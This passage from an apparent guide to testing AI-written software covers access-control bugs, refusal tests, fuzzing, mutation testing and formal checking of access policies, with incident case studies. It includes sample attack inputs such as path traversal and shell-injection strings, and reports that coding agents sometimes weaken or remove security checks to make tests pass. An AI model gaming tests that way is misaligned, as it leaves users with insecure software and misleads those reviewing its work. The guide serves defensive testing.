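@app.post("/documents/export")
@login_required
def export_documents():
    ids = request.json["ids"]
    return make_zip(Document.query.filter(Document.id.in_(ids)))
```

Search, bulk actions, previews and attachments often have the same problem. In one application from Deng and colleagues' study, the agent wrote a check for a new group of routes and left 11 older routes without it.

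**Getting the logic backwards.** The plainest case refuses exactly the people it should admit:

```python
if current_user.is_authenticated:
    abort(403)    # 403 means "refused"
```

Other mistakes in logic are easier to miss:

```python
if user.org_id != document.org_id and user.role != "manager":
    abort(403)
```

The author wanted managers to have wider access. But the condition refuses a request only if the organisations differ *and* the user is not a manager, so a manager at any client can open every client's documents.

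**Checking only in the browser.** This JavaScript shows the delete button only to people who may use it:

```javascript
{(user.role === "manager" || doc.ownerId === user.id) &&
  <button onClick={() => deleteDocument(doc.id)}>Delete</button>}
```

If only the page checks whether a user may delete a document, any logged-in user can delete any document. The delete button just sends a request to the server, and an attacker can send the same request without the page. The page will still look right to everyone who tries it.

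**A database rule that is always true.** Some applications let the browser query the database directly and rely on the database to decide, row by row, what each user may see. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, calls this row-level security. Supabase, a hosting service built on PostgreSQL, is popular for generated applications. A rule can look like this:

```sql
CREATE POLICY read_documents ON documents
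FOR SELECT USING (true);
```

The condition in brackets decides whether a user may read a row, and here it is true for every user and row. Such a rule is a quick way to clear a permission error during development. By default, PostgreSQL grants access if any rule allows it, so a `true` rule left in by mistake stops the narrower rules beside it from restricting access.

A rule can also be too broad when it appears to make a comparison:

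```sql
CREATE POLICY read_documents ON documents
FOR SELECT USING (EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM members
  WHERE members.user_id = auth.uid()
    AND members.org_id = org_id));
```

Both tables have a column called `org_id`. Inside the inner query, the bare name refers to the one in `members`, so the last line compares that column with itself, and anyone who belongs to any organisation can read every document. The line should use `documents.org_id` instead. PostgreSQL's list of stored rules, `pg_policies`, fills in the table names and prints `members.org_id = members.org_id`, which makes the mistake easier to see.

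Faulty database rules have exposed many small applications. Employees of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, found that 170 of 1,645 applications built with Lovable exposed users' data through misconfigured databases, according to Slashdot's *The Hottest New Vibe Coding Startup May Be a Sitting Duck*, which summarises a 2025 report by the news site Semafor. Lovable replied that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security", Semafor reported.

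### Turning the table into tests

A short program can generate all 35 tests from the table:

```python
ACTIONS = ["read", "edit", "share", "delete", "export"]
RULE = {
    ("visitor", "anyone's"):    [],
    ("member",  "own"):         ACTIONS,
    ("member",  "colleague's"): ["read"],
    ("member",  "other org's"): [],
    ("manager", "own"):         ACTIONS,
    ("manager", "colleague's"): ACTIONS,
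    ("manager", "other org's"): [],
}
CASES = [(who, whose, action, action in allowed)
         for (who, whose), allowed in RULE.items()
         for action in ACTIONS]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("who, whose, action, allowed", CASES)
def test_access(who, whose, action, allowed):
    document = make_document(who, whose)
    before = stored_state(document)
    reply = send(who, action, document)
    if allowed:
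        assert reply.status_code < 300
    else:
        assert reply.status_code in (401, 403, 404)
        assert document.text not in reply.text
        assert stored_state(document) == before
```

The developer has to supply three helper functions. `make_document` creates a document with the right owner, `send` logs in and makes the request, and `stored_state` reads the document and its sharing list from the database. An agent can write these, but a person who knows the business should approve `RULE`.

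`send` must contact the server directly, because a test that clicks through the web page will pass when there is no delete button, even if the server would still accept a delete request. If the browser queries the database directly, `send` must also use the same kind of database account as a real user, because PostgreSQL does not apply row-level rules to administrators or, by default, to a table's owner.

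The last two lines of the test matter because some servers carry out a request and then return an error. A denial test can also pass for the wrong reason, such as a typo in the address that makes the server return "not found" to everyone. To rule this out, the tester can repeat each denied request from an account that has permission and confirm that it succeeds.

The number of failing tests for each error follows from the table. The counts for the export and delete errors assume that the server still checks that the user is logged in.

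| Error | Failures among 16 allowed cases | Failures among 19 denied cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every route checks login only | 0 | 14 |
| Export route checks login only | 0 | 3 |
| Login check inverted on every route | 16 | 5 |
| Read check admits managers of any organisation | 0 | 1 |
| Ownership check for delete only in the browser | 0 | 3 |
| Database rule for reading always true | 0 | 3 |

The 16 allowed cases reveal only the inverted check. The error with managers shows up in only one of 35 tests, so a tester who picks a few denials by hand could easily miss it.

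### States and indirect routes

The 35 cases cover only complete records in ordinary use. Real documents may be archived or come from an older system, and some records have no organisation.

Someone must first decide the rule for archived documents. If nobody may edit or share them, six of the 16 allowed cases become denials. Imported documents need a separate run because an import script may leave the owner blank or name the administrator who ran it, which would give that person full rights over every imported document. Running the table for ordinary, archived and imported documents tests 105 cases in total.

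Missing organisations add 30 more cases, and access should be denied in all of them. The user's organisation, the document's or both can be missing, for each of the two roles (member and manager) and each of the five actions. Only the cases where both are missing catch the `None` comparison that affected wger.

Some actions change the facts the rule depends on. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder pointed out that finding out whether a user can access a file also requires checking whether that user can change who has access. On the document server, tests should check that if a member shares a document with someone in another organisation, the recipient still can't open it. They should also check that members can't edit a document's organisation number or change the role in their own profile to "manager".

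Tests of indirect routes have to fit the feature. To test search, a tester can put an unusual word in another organisation's document and search for it. The reply should contain neither the document nor a count of one hidden result. For bulk actions, the tester can send a list with a permitted document first and a forbidden one second, because some code checks only the first item.

Finding all the routes is harder. The applications in Duarte and colleagues' collection had a median of 220, and one had 999. Most web frameworks can print a list of their routes, so a script can call each one once as a visitor and once as a member of the wrong organisation, which makes 440 requests for the median application. The script should fail if any route outside a short, approved list of public pages returns data. It should reread the list of routes on every run so that it covers any that an agent has recently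 added.

### Default denial and a single check

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles that make an access rule easier to check. Under default denial, which they call "fail-safe defaults", a request fails unless a rule explicitly allows it. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to deny access that should be allowed, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be denied.

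Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with AI app-building tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made everything public unless the user changed a setting.

Saltzer and Schroeder also require a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since that result may no longer hold. A tester can check for this by logging in as a manager, having an administrator demote the account, and repeating a manager's request without logging in again.

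A single function can hold the whole rule for documents:

```python
def can(user, action, document):
    if user is None or user.org_id is None:
        return False
    if action not in ACTIONS or document.org_id != user.org_id:
        return False
    if user.role == "manager":
        return True
    if user.role == "member":
        return action == "read" or document.owner_id == user.id
    return False
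```

The last line denies access to every role the author did not think of. If someone later adds an "auditor" role, auditors will have no access until a person decides what they may do.

A reviewer can compare these ten lines with the table in a few minutes, and the function is small enough for a formal proof. If each of 220 routes has its own version of the check, the reviewer has to compare 220 pieces of code. Even if each version independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^220, or about 11%.

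A central function protects only the routes that call it. The first wger repair introduced a shared helper and still missed three pages. It is safer to give routes no other way to obtain a document:

```python
def get_document(user, action, doc_id):
    document = Document.query.get(doc_id)
    if document is None or not can(user, action, document):
        abort(404)
    return document
```

The reviewer can then search the code for `Document.query`. Any use outside this function might bypass the check. The search won't find code that reaches the same table another way, such as through a hand-written database command, so the tests on every route are still necessary.

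The drawback of centralising is that a mistake in `can` affects all routes at once. But the 35 cases test `can` directly, and they are much more likely to find a mistake there than in a forgotten export route.

### Two exposed applications

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education application built with Lovable. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the application had more than 100,000 views on Lovable's Discover page, where Lovable had featured it. Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. He described the logic of the main one as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access" (quoted in TechRadar). Anonymous visitors could see the records of more than 18,000 users, delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails.

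Testing the visitor row of the table would have caught this, provided that the table also listed actions such as deleting an account and changing a balance. Any test that called the faulty function as a logged-in user and checked that it worked would also have caught it. According to SC Media, Lovable's position is that users are responsible for fixing security problems before they publish. Many of those users can't read the code, but they could fill in a table of who may do what and try the visitor row by hand.

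Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed its whole database in January 2026. Its founder had said publicly that he did not write a single line of the code. Wiz, the security company that investigated the site, explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that the page's JavaScript contained a key to the site's Supabase database. Supabase intends such keys to be public and relies on row-level rules to limit what they can do, but Moltbook had no such rules in force. When Wiz used the key to request three rows from the table of agents, the database returned the agents' secret access tokens instead of an empty list or an error. The database held about 1.5 million of these tokens, along with private messages and 35,000 email addresses.

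The repair took several attempts. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and by 23:29 Moltbook's team had secured three tables. It secured four more at 00:13. At 00:31, Wiz found that anyone could still change posts, and proved it by editing one on the live site. The team blocked write access at 00:44. At 00:50, Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held another 29,000 email addresses, and the team secured those at 01:00.

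A single test that tried to read the table of agents as a visitor would have caught the original exposure. The partial repairs show why tests have to cover every table and operation. Wiz's account names ten tables that the team had to close, plus the table of posts. Testing whether a visitor can read, add, change and delete data in each of the 11 tables takes 44 requests. Reading public posts should succeed, but testing the other 43 requests after the first repair would have shown the team which tables were still open and that visitors could still change posts they were only meant to read.

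## Testing defensive code with hostile inputs

Defensive code, such as an input filter, a rate limit or a signature check, serves only to stop misuse. It is the hardest kind of code to check through normal use, because nothing visible happens when it works. If a developer deleted every defence from the document server, honest users would still find all their documents.

Models usually write some defence, so a reviewer who asks only whether the code checks its input can miss a vulnerability. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, tested models and coding agents on 307 programming tasks and audited a sample of the failures by hand. Nine of the ten programs that failed to control their input had a guard, such as a pattern match or a list of forbidden strings, but it did not cover the attack.

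### Four defences with a hole

**A path filter that compares text.** Suppose the document server keeps shared files in the folder `/srv/files`. This function turns the name a user asks for into a full path and refuses anything outside the folder:

```python
ROOT = "/srv/files"

def locate(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, name))
    if not path.startswith(ROOT):
        raise PermissionError(name)
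    return path
```

`realpath` works out where a path really leads. It follows links and resolves each `..`, which means "go up one folder". The function therefore refuses `../../etc/passwd`. But `../files-private/salaries.csv` leads to `/srv/files-private/salaries.csv`, which also starts with the characters `/srv/files`, so the function accepts it. The comparison has to end at a folder boundary:

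```python
    if path != ROOT and not path.startswith(ROOT + "/"):
```

**A filter that checks before decoding.** A web address can represent any character with a percent sign and a code, such as `%2e` for a full stop.

```python
def download(raw_name):
    if ".." in raw_name:
        abort(400)
    return send_file(ROOT + "/" + unquote(raw_name))
```

The name `%2e%2e/files-private/salaries.csv` contains no `..` when the filter looks at it. `unquote` then decodes it and puts the dots back. Some web frameworks decode the address before this function receives it, in which case an attacker can encode the name twice. The correction is to check the fully decoded name, and to use exactly the value that passed the check:

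```python
def download(raw_name):
    return send_file(locate(unquote(raw_name)))
```

**An exception handler that fails open.** This function should accept a message only if its digital signature is valid:

```python
def signature_ok(message, signature):
    try:
        public_key.verify(signature, message)
    except InvalidSignature:
        return False
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not check signature")
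    return True
```

A forged signature raises `InvalidSignature`, and the function refuses it. If the sender leaves the signature out, however, `signature` is `None`, `verify` raises a different error, and the function logs a warning and returns `True`. In the corrected version, `True` can only follow a successful check:

```python
    try:
        public_key.verify(signature, message)
        return True
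    except Exception:
        return False
```

**A rate limiter that trusts the client.** This one allows five login attempts a minute from each address:

```python
def too_many_attempts(request):
    client = request.headers.get("X-Forwarded-For", request.remote_addr)
    return count_last_minute(client) > 5
```

`X-Forwarded-For` is a header in which a proxy, a server that passes requests on, records the address a request came from. Anyone can send this header, so an attacker who puts a new address in it with every guess looks like a new visitor to the limiter each time. If the limiter protects a six-digit code, trying all million codes takes 139 days at five guesses a minute, but only 17 minutes at 1,000 guesses a second without an effective limit.

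The limiter should count by `request.remote_addr`, the address of the machine that opened the connection. If the company runs its own proxy in front of the server, that address is the proxy's, so the code should instead use the entry the proxy added to the header, normally the last one.

### Refusal tests

A refusal test sends the code an input that it must refuse and fails if the code accepts it. The denial tests for access rules work the same way. For the path filter, a developer might write:

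```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", [
    "../../etc/passwd",
    "/etc/passwd",
    "reports/../../../etc/passwd",
    "..",
])
def test_refuses(name):
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        locate(name)
```

The faulty filter passes all four tests. They would catch a filter that didn't resolve `..`, but none uses a folder whose name begins with `files`. Adding `../files-private/salaries.csv` to the list exposes the fault. One test is also enough to expose the fault in each of the other defences: an encoded `..`, a message without a signature, and six quick login attempts with six different headers.

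A refusal test checks that the code rejects a particular input, and its oracle is a person's decision that the input should be rejected. These tests take little effort, are easy to read, and keep known faults from returning, but they find only the faults that somebody thought of.

Security specialists can think of more hostile inputs. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 98 tasks based on past vulnerabilities at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Security experts wrote the tests. A program first has to pass its functional tests, and the model gets up to three chances to repair it using the error messages. If the program passes, the benchmark then attacks it with proof-of-concept inputs.

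One of the tasks shows how easily a list of attacks can miss a flaw. The model has to repair a function that measures the delay to another computer by building a `ping` command and handing it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The tests add a second command to the computer's address, using a semicolon, a pipe, a backtick, a dollar sign with brackets, a line break, two ampersands or a double quote. But the flawed function puts the address in single quotes, and the shell treats everything between them as plain text, so none of these seven inputs can harm it. An input that contains a single quote can end the quoted text and start a new command. The experts included a separate test for quotes, but a tester who tried only the first seven attacks would have passed the flawed function.

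The same tests look for an attack's effect rather than the function's return value, which may reveal nothing. Each injected command tries to create a file with a random name, and the test then checks whether that file exists. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that receive a forbidden path. Both return `None` and exit normally, but a record of their execution shows that one tried to open the file and the other rejected the path.

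Some flaws, like passwords written into the code and weak encryption, have no visible effect. For these, Chen and colleagues let several language models vote on whether the program is secure.

### Property-based testing

A property-based test replaces the list of inputs with a rule that must hold for all of them. A generator produces inputs, and an oracle checks the rule on each one. For the path filter, the rule is that for every name the filter accepts, the resolved path lies inside the permitted folder. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, it looks like this:

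```python
def inside(path):
    real = Path(path).resolve()
    return Path(ROOT) in [real, *real.parents]

@given(st.text())
def test_never_leaves_folder(name):
    try:
        path = locate(name)
    except (PermissionError, ValueError):
        return                     # a refusal is safe
    assert inside(path)
```

`inside` checks whether `/srv/files` is one of the folders above the file. It compares whole folder names, so `files-private` doesn't match `files`. It also resolves the path itself, in case `locate` didn't.

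The rule is right, but this test will almost certainly miss the fault. `st.text()` produces arbitrary text, and the shortest names that expose the fault through `..` begin with the eight characters `../files`. If a generator picked each character at random from the 95 on an English keyboard, about one name in 6.6 quadrillion would start that way, and Hypothesis tries only 100 names by default.

A better generator builds names from parts that mean something to the filter:

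```python
PARTS = ["..", ".", "reports", "files", "files-private", "etc"]
names = st.lists(st.sampled_from(PARTS),
                 min_size=3, max_size=3).map("/".join)
```

This generator can produce 216 different names, and seven of them expose the fault. A hundred random draws include at least one of the seven about 96% of the time, and a simple loop could try all 216. If the tester leaves `files-private` out of the list, none of the generated names expose the fault. A useful habit is to give the generator every constant in the code under test, along with a slightly longer and a slightly shorter version of each.

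Experiments with generated tests show the same dependence on the generator. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet write property-based tests and ordinary example-based tests for 16 short programs with known faults. Each kind found 11 of the faults, and together they found 13. The example-based tests caught two faults that the property-based tests missed. One affected numbers of zero or below, but every generator started at one. The other appeared with strings ending in two spaces, which the generator never produced. Conversely, a generator that went up to 100 exposed a slow program that the example-based tests missed because they stopped at 35.

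Models can write property tests that find real faults in mature software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write such tests for ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and two compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, and maintainers have so far confirmed 65 previously unreported faults. Of the tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation.

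Security properties often have no such documentation. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, earlier research found that model-written properties were frequently false or as trivial as "the function returns a value of the right type." The faulty path filter satisfies that property on every input. A person should therefore read the assertion before trusting the result.

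### Fuzzing

A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs and changes them at random, for instance by deleting or repeating characters. It records which branches of the program each new input reaches. If an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over thousands of runs, the fuzzer gets to code that purely random text would be unlikely to reach.

By default, a fuzzer uses crashes as its oracle. On current versions of Python, it would soon report that a name containing a null character makes `realpath` raise an unexpected error. This error is harmless here because the server sends no file. The fuzzer would not report `../files-private/salaries.csv`, which the filter accepts without an error. To find that fault, the tester has to add the `inside` assertion to the function the fuzzer calls.

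Code coverage is also a poor guide for this filter, which has only two outcomes. An ordinary file name reaches one and `../../etc/passwd` reaches the other. A name in `files-private` takes the same branch as a name in `files`, so coverage doesn't lead the fuzzer to keep inputs that come close to the fault. Good starting inputs help. If the tester supplies `/srv/files`, the fuzzer can reach `/srv/filesx` by adding one letter. `os.path.join` drops the root folder when the name is itself a full path, so the result is still `/srv/filesx`, which the filter accepts, and the assertion fails.

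Fuzzing works best on code that parses complicated input, such as files, particularly in languages like C, where a mistake can corrupt memory. Naziri and colleagues tested two compilers for 12 hours with two specialised fuzzers and the property-writing agent. The fuzzers caused 23 and 4 crashes and the agent caused 4, with none in common. The fuzzers reached more of the compilers' code, while most of the faults the agent found were wrong results that cause no crash.

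Signature checks need a different kind of mutation, because a random change usually produces an input that any checker rejects. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) describes tests for programs that check a common signature format. The tests change the format's grammar, for example by swapping two fields, so that the result is still almost valid. Tests based on 1,500 altered grammars reproduced 10 of 13 categories of violation, including all five that would let an attacker forge a signature.

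### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and reports any disagreement. The second program is the oracle, so nobody has to write down the right answers. Python's `pathlib` library has its own test for whether one path lies inside another:

```python
def reference_accepts(name):
    return (Path(ROOT) / name).resolve().is_relative_to(ROOT)
```

On the 216 names from the better generator, the faulty filter and this function disagree on seven, all in `files-private`. The comparison would also reveal a filter that is too strict, because it fails when the filter refuses a name the library would have accepted, whereas the property test above never fails on a refusal.

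The method depends on the generator as much as property-based testing does, and it misses any mistake that both programs share. `locate` and `pathlib` both rely on Python's `realpath`, so a fault in that function would affect both answers. Neither program can detect an attacker who replaces a harmless file with a link after the check and before the server opens the file. A test for this attack has to replace the file during that interval.

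The best available reference is often an older version of the same code. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up working programs without changing what they do. They compared each new version with the original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently. Of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently, 202 (about 22%) still passed the existing tests. The models were well behind the current frontier (the best was GPT-4o), so the 19% to 35% range is probably too high for today's models. The 22% figure depends more on the tests than on the models.

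An old version of the code is a bad reference for differential testing if it contains a vulnerability. If a model rewrites a faulty path filter and fixes it by accident, the test will report the fix as an error.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves: a tool or a person makes a small change to the code, such as deleting a condition, and runs the tests again. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) calls the altered program a mutant, which is killed if a test detects the change and survives otherwise. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

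For defensive code, the most useful mutants delete or weaken a check. The table gives each test's result on four weakened versions of the corrected path filter. The property test uses the better generator.

| Change to the corrected filter | Four refusal tests | Same tests plus `../files-private/salaries.csv` | Property test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | fail | fail | fails |
| Remove `realpath` | fail | fail | fails |
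| Compare with `ROOT` instead of `ROOT + "/"` | pass | fail | fails in about 96% of runs |
| Replace `realpath` with `normpath`, which resolves `..` but doesn't follow links | pass | pass | passes |

The third change restores the original fault, and the four original tests don't catch it. The last mutant passes every test, which matters if users can get a link into the folder, for example by uploading an archive that contains one. To catch this mutant, the tester has to create a link in `/srv/files` that points to a folder outside it, then request a file through that link.

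The procedure also catches tests that aren't running. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who recreated failures to see whether the matching checks would fail. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. In the same project, one audit had stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted.

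Mutation testing needs no new oracle because the existing tests serve as one. But it can only break checks that already exist. If a login page has no rate limit, mutation testing has no such check to remove, so a perfect mutation score is no evidence that the page is safe.

### Programs that passed every public test

An experiment from October 2026 shows that functional tests can reveal little about a program's defences. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues had 15 models write four kinds of network program: a DNS resolver, which looks up the addresses of websites; a gateway that reassembles messages sent in fragments; an HTTP forwarder; and a firewall. They then ran 26 scripted attacks against the programs, with between four and nine for each kind.

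To confirm that their attacks tested what they were meant to test, the researchers wrote a secure version of each program in which they could switch off each check separately. They kept an attack only if the secure version blocked it and the version without the relevant check did not. This is mutation testing applied to attacks, and a team can do the same with its own refusal tests.

The models worked under three conditions. In the first, they had one attempt and no tests. In the second, they could run a small public suite of functional tests, none of which included an attack, and had up to three rounds of repair. The third added a full security specification.

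Under the second condition, Kimi-2.6 wrote three reassembly programs that each passed the full public suite. Of the attacks with a clear outcome, 8 of 9 succeeded against each of the first two programs and 6 of 7 against the third. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them together without checking for overlaps, although the instructions had listed a rule about them. An attacker can use overlapping fragments to make two computers read different contents from the same message. When the model also received the full security specification, two of the nine attacks succeeded against the second of its three programs and none succeeded against the other two.

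Without tests, no more than 9% of attacks succeeded against any model's reassembly programs. Kimi-2.6 therefore did far worse with the public tests (22 of 25 attacks succeeded) than without them, although three programs per condition is a small sample. Li and colleagues also point to the HTTP forwarders of MiniMax-2.5. Attacks on them succeeded 25% of the time without tests, 42% with test feedback, and 25% with the security specification. With four attacks on each of three programs, successes rose from about three to five with test feedback, which could be chance. Test feedback did not harm most models, and the median attack success rate against reassembly programs fell from 2% to zero.

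Li and colleagues' explanation is that an agent repairing its code to pass the tests can introduce a weakness in the part it repairs, though the experiment did not isolate this cause. The agent stops when the tests pass, and a program passes with or without the security check, so the tests do not favor the secure version. A failing test can even lead the agent to remove the check. Suppose a strict path filter refuses a legitimate file that sits behind a link, and a functional test fails. The agent can add an exception for that one link or weaken the comparison for every path, and the test will pass either way. Some of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found in live applications arose this way.

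The DNS resolvers show the same effect on a single rule. A resolver stores each answer for as long as the answer specifies, so the security specification set an upper limit to keep a forged answer from staying in use for months. The public tests checked that stored answers expire, but not that the limit applies. Half of the 14 models that produced resolvers wrote some without the limit. When Li and colleagues had the models act as a resolver in conversation, 14 of 15 applied it.

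Models also left out defences they knew about. One protection against forged answers is to mix capital and small letters at random in each query and reject any reply that doesn't repeat them. When the researchers asked what a resolver should check, 13 of the 14 models mentioned this defence, but the specification didn't include it and all 42 resolvers lacked it. After the researchers added one paragraph asking for it, the corresponding attack succeeded in 34% of the decided runs instead of 100%. Running an attack is therefore a better test of the code than asking the model whether it knows about the attack.

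### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Agents commonly write tests for their own code, and these may be the only tests a developer sees. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give three reasons why such tests are weak evidence that the code is correct. The agent may aim to pass the tests rather than write correct code, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, or it may write correct code but test only the cases it had considered.

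In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberate faults. The first copy's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the second copy's caught 95.4%.

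Two of the faults tied a security-relevant value to a login session instead of the user. One of these values was the label the server uses to recognise a repeated payment. The builder had correctly tied both values to the user every time but never tested this, so its tests missed both faults in all ten trials. The second copy's tests caught them in six. A later edit that introduced either fault would have passed all the builder's tests.

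The gain was uneven. Both sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, and on one service they didn't differ. Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the study doesn't show how well either set catches an agent's own mistakes. With GPT-5.5 as the tester, the tests were no better than the builder's, but one pair of models is too few to tell whether using a tester from a different provider helps in general.

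Separate testers also raise false alarms. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests required behaviour that the specification did not. The researchers' own software caused a larger problem because it could not run tests written with `pytest.mark.parametrize` (the form used for the path filter above) and counted them as failures. Even after Sion and April corrected this, the second copy's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs from release, so somebody has to examine a failure before acting on it.

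A shared misunderstanding is more dangerous when the agent derives the expected answers from the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) gives an example in which a fault reverses a check for a missing component. The generated test expects an error in the ordinary case, so it passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody repairs it. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that locked in a fault expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. Refusal tests also expect errors. A model that wrote such tests from the code of the education application described earlier, which turned away logged-in users, might well have required the server to keep turning those users away.

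The expected answers for refusal tests should therefore come from the written rule, and a person or a fresh session should produce them before seeing the code. Sion and April also keep these tests away from the agent that writes the program, so that it can't adapt its code to them. When a test fails, the agent receives the input, what the program did, and the rule it broke. For the path filter, the agent would learn that the server returned the file when given the name `../files-private/salaries.csv`, and that every accepted path must lie inside `/srv/files`.

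## Checking generated access policies and configuration files

An access policy is a file of rules, written in a specialized language, that sets out who may do what in a cloud service or an application. A computer can often check a policy against every possible request, which a tester cannot do for an ordinary program. This check is useful because current models get many policies wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to write policies for 375 sets of requirements. Almost all the results were valid code, but only about a third met every requirement.

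### How a policy decides a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, writes its policies as lists of statements like this one:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/developers"},
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::company-files/project-data/*"
}
```

The statement lets developers read any file whose name begins with `project-data/` in the storage area `company-files`. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any text. A statement can also include conditions, such as a range of network addresses.

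AWS refuses every request by default. It allows a request only if at least one Allow statement matches it and no Deny statement does. The order of the statements makes no difference. For a request *x*, with Allow statements A1, A2 and so on and Deny statements D1, D2 and so on:

allowed(*x*) = (A1(*x*) or A2(*x*) or ...) and not (D1(*x*) or D2(*x*) or ...)

So adding an Allow statement can never remove access, and adding a Deny statement can never grant it. Edits to existing statements are harder to judge. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a musician who wants to publish a few songs. The first version of the policy allows everything and denies everything, so nobody can read any file. The musician then changes the Deny statement to cover everything except `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` and `lyrics/A1/*.txt`. Each name added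 to that list of exceptions makes more files readable.

A policy statement only compares parts of the request with fixed values and patterns. Unlike a general program, it can't loop, remember earlier requests or call other programs, so the whole policy amounts to one logical formula. An SMT solver either finds values that satisfy such a formula or shows that none exist. If the formula describes a forbidden request that the policy allows, showing that no values satisfy it proves that the policy allows no forbidden requests. But the solver doesn't always finish. In one of Vatsa and colleagues' experiments, 26 of 546 comparisons ran out of time.

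### Comparing two policies

To compare policies P1 and P2, the solver looks for a request that satisfies each of these formulas:

- P1 and not P2 (a request that only P1 allows)
- P2 and not P1 (a request that only P2 allows)

| P1 and not P2 | P2 and not P1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | The policies allow the same requests |
| found | none | P1 is more permissive |
| none | found | P2 is more permissive |
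| found | found | Each allows something the other refuses |

Vatsa and colleagues give an example of a slightly wrong policy written by a model. The requirement is that developers may read project files, which the company keeps under `project-data/*`, but the model writes `project-*`. If P1 is the generated policy and P2 the intended one, the first formula is satisfied by any name that begins with `project-` but not with `project-data/`, such as `project-payroll/salaries.csv`. No name satisfies the second formula, because every name that begins with `project-data/` also begins with `project-`. The generated policy is therefore over-permissive, and the payroll file is a counterexample.

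The solver works without a list of existing files, so it may return a name that nobody uses. This helps because a wildcard also covers names that nobody has used yet. If `project-data` is the company's only project folder today, every test on real files will pass, but the policy will expose `project-payroll` as soon as somebody creates it.

AWS's own tool for this kind of analysis, Zelkova, translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Quacky, a tool from university researchers, also counts the requests that one of two policies allows and the other denies.

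The comparison needs a second policy, and the intended one may not be written down. For a change to a working system, the previous version can be used instead, and the two formulas then show what access the change added and removed. Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 policies that researchers had altered slightly with the originals. The altered version was more permissive in 302 cases and less permissive in 48. In another 126 cases the text had changed but the access hadn't, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

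### An exception that lifts the wrong restriction

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Its designers deliberately left out features that would stop a solver from analysing it. A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules, which combine as Allow and Deny do in AWS.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a common mistake with a company's rules for payments. Only finance managers may make them, and never outside business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A slightly simplified version of their example looks like a natural translation:

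```
// approved invoices, during business hours
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.isBusinessHours && resource.invoice.approved
       && principal.isFinanceManager };

// exception for the corporate network
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.onCorporateNetwork && principal.isFinanceManager };
```

The network exception was meant to lift only the requirement for an approved invoice, but it is a separate rule without the business-hours condition, so it lifts that restriction too. A finance manager in the office can therefore issue a payment at midnight.

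A careful tester might try each restriction and the exception once. Those tests are the first five rows of this table, but the fault appears only in the sixth.

| Finance manager | Business hours | Invoice approved | Corporate network | Correct answer | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
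| yes | yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | yes | yes | refuse | **allow** |

Four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations. The requirement allows three of them and the policy allows five. A person could check all 16 by hand, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number, and names and amounts make it practically endless. The solver only has to look for a request that the policy allows and that falls outside business hours.

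Zhou and colleagues repair the policy by adding one rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.isBusinessHours };
```

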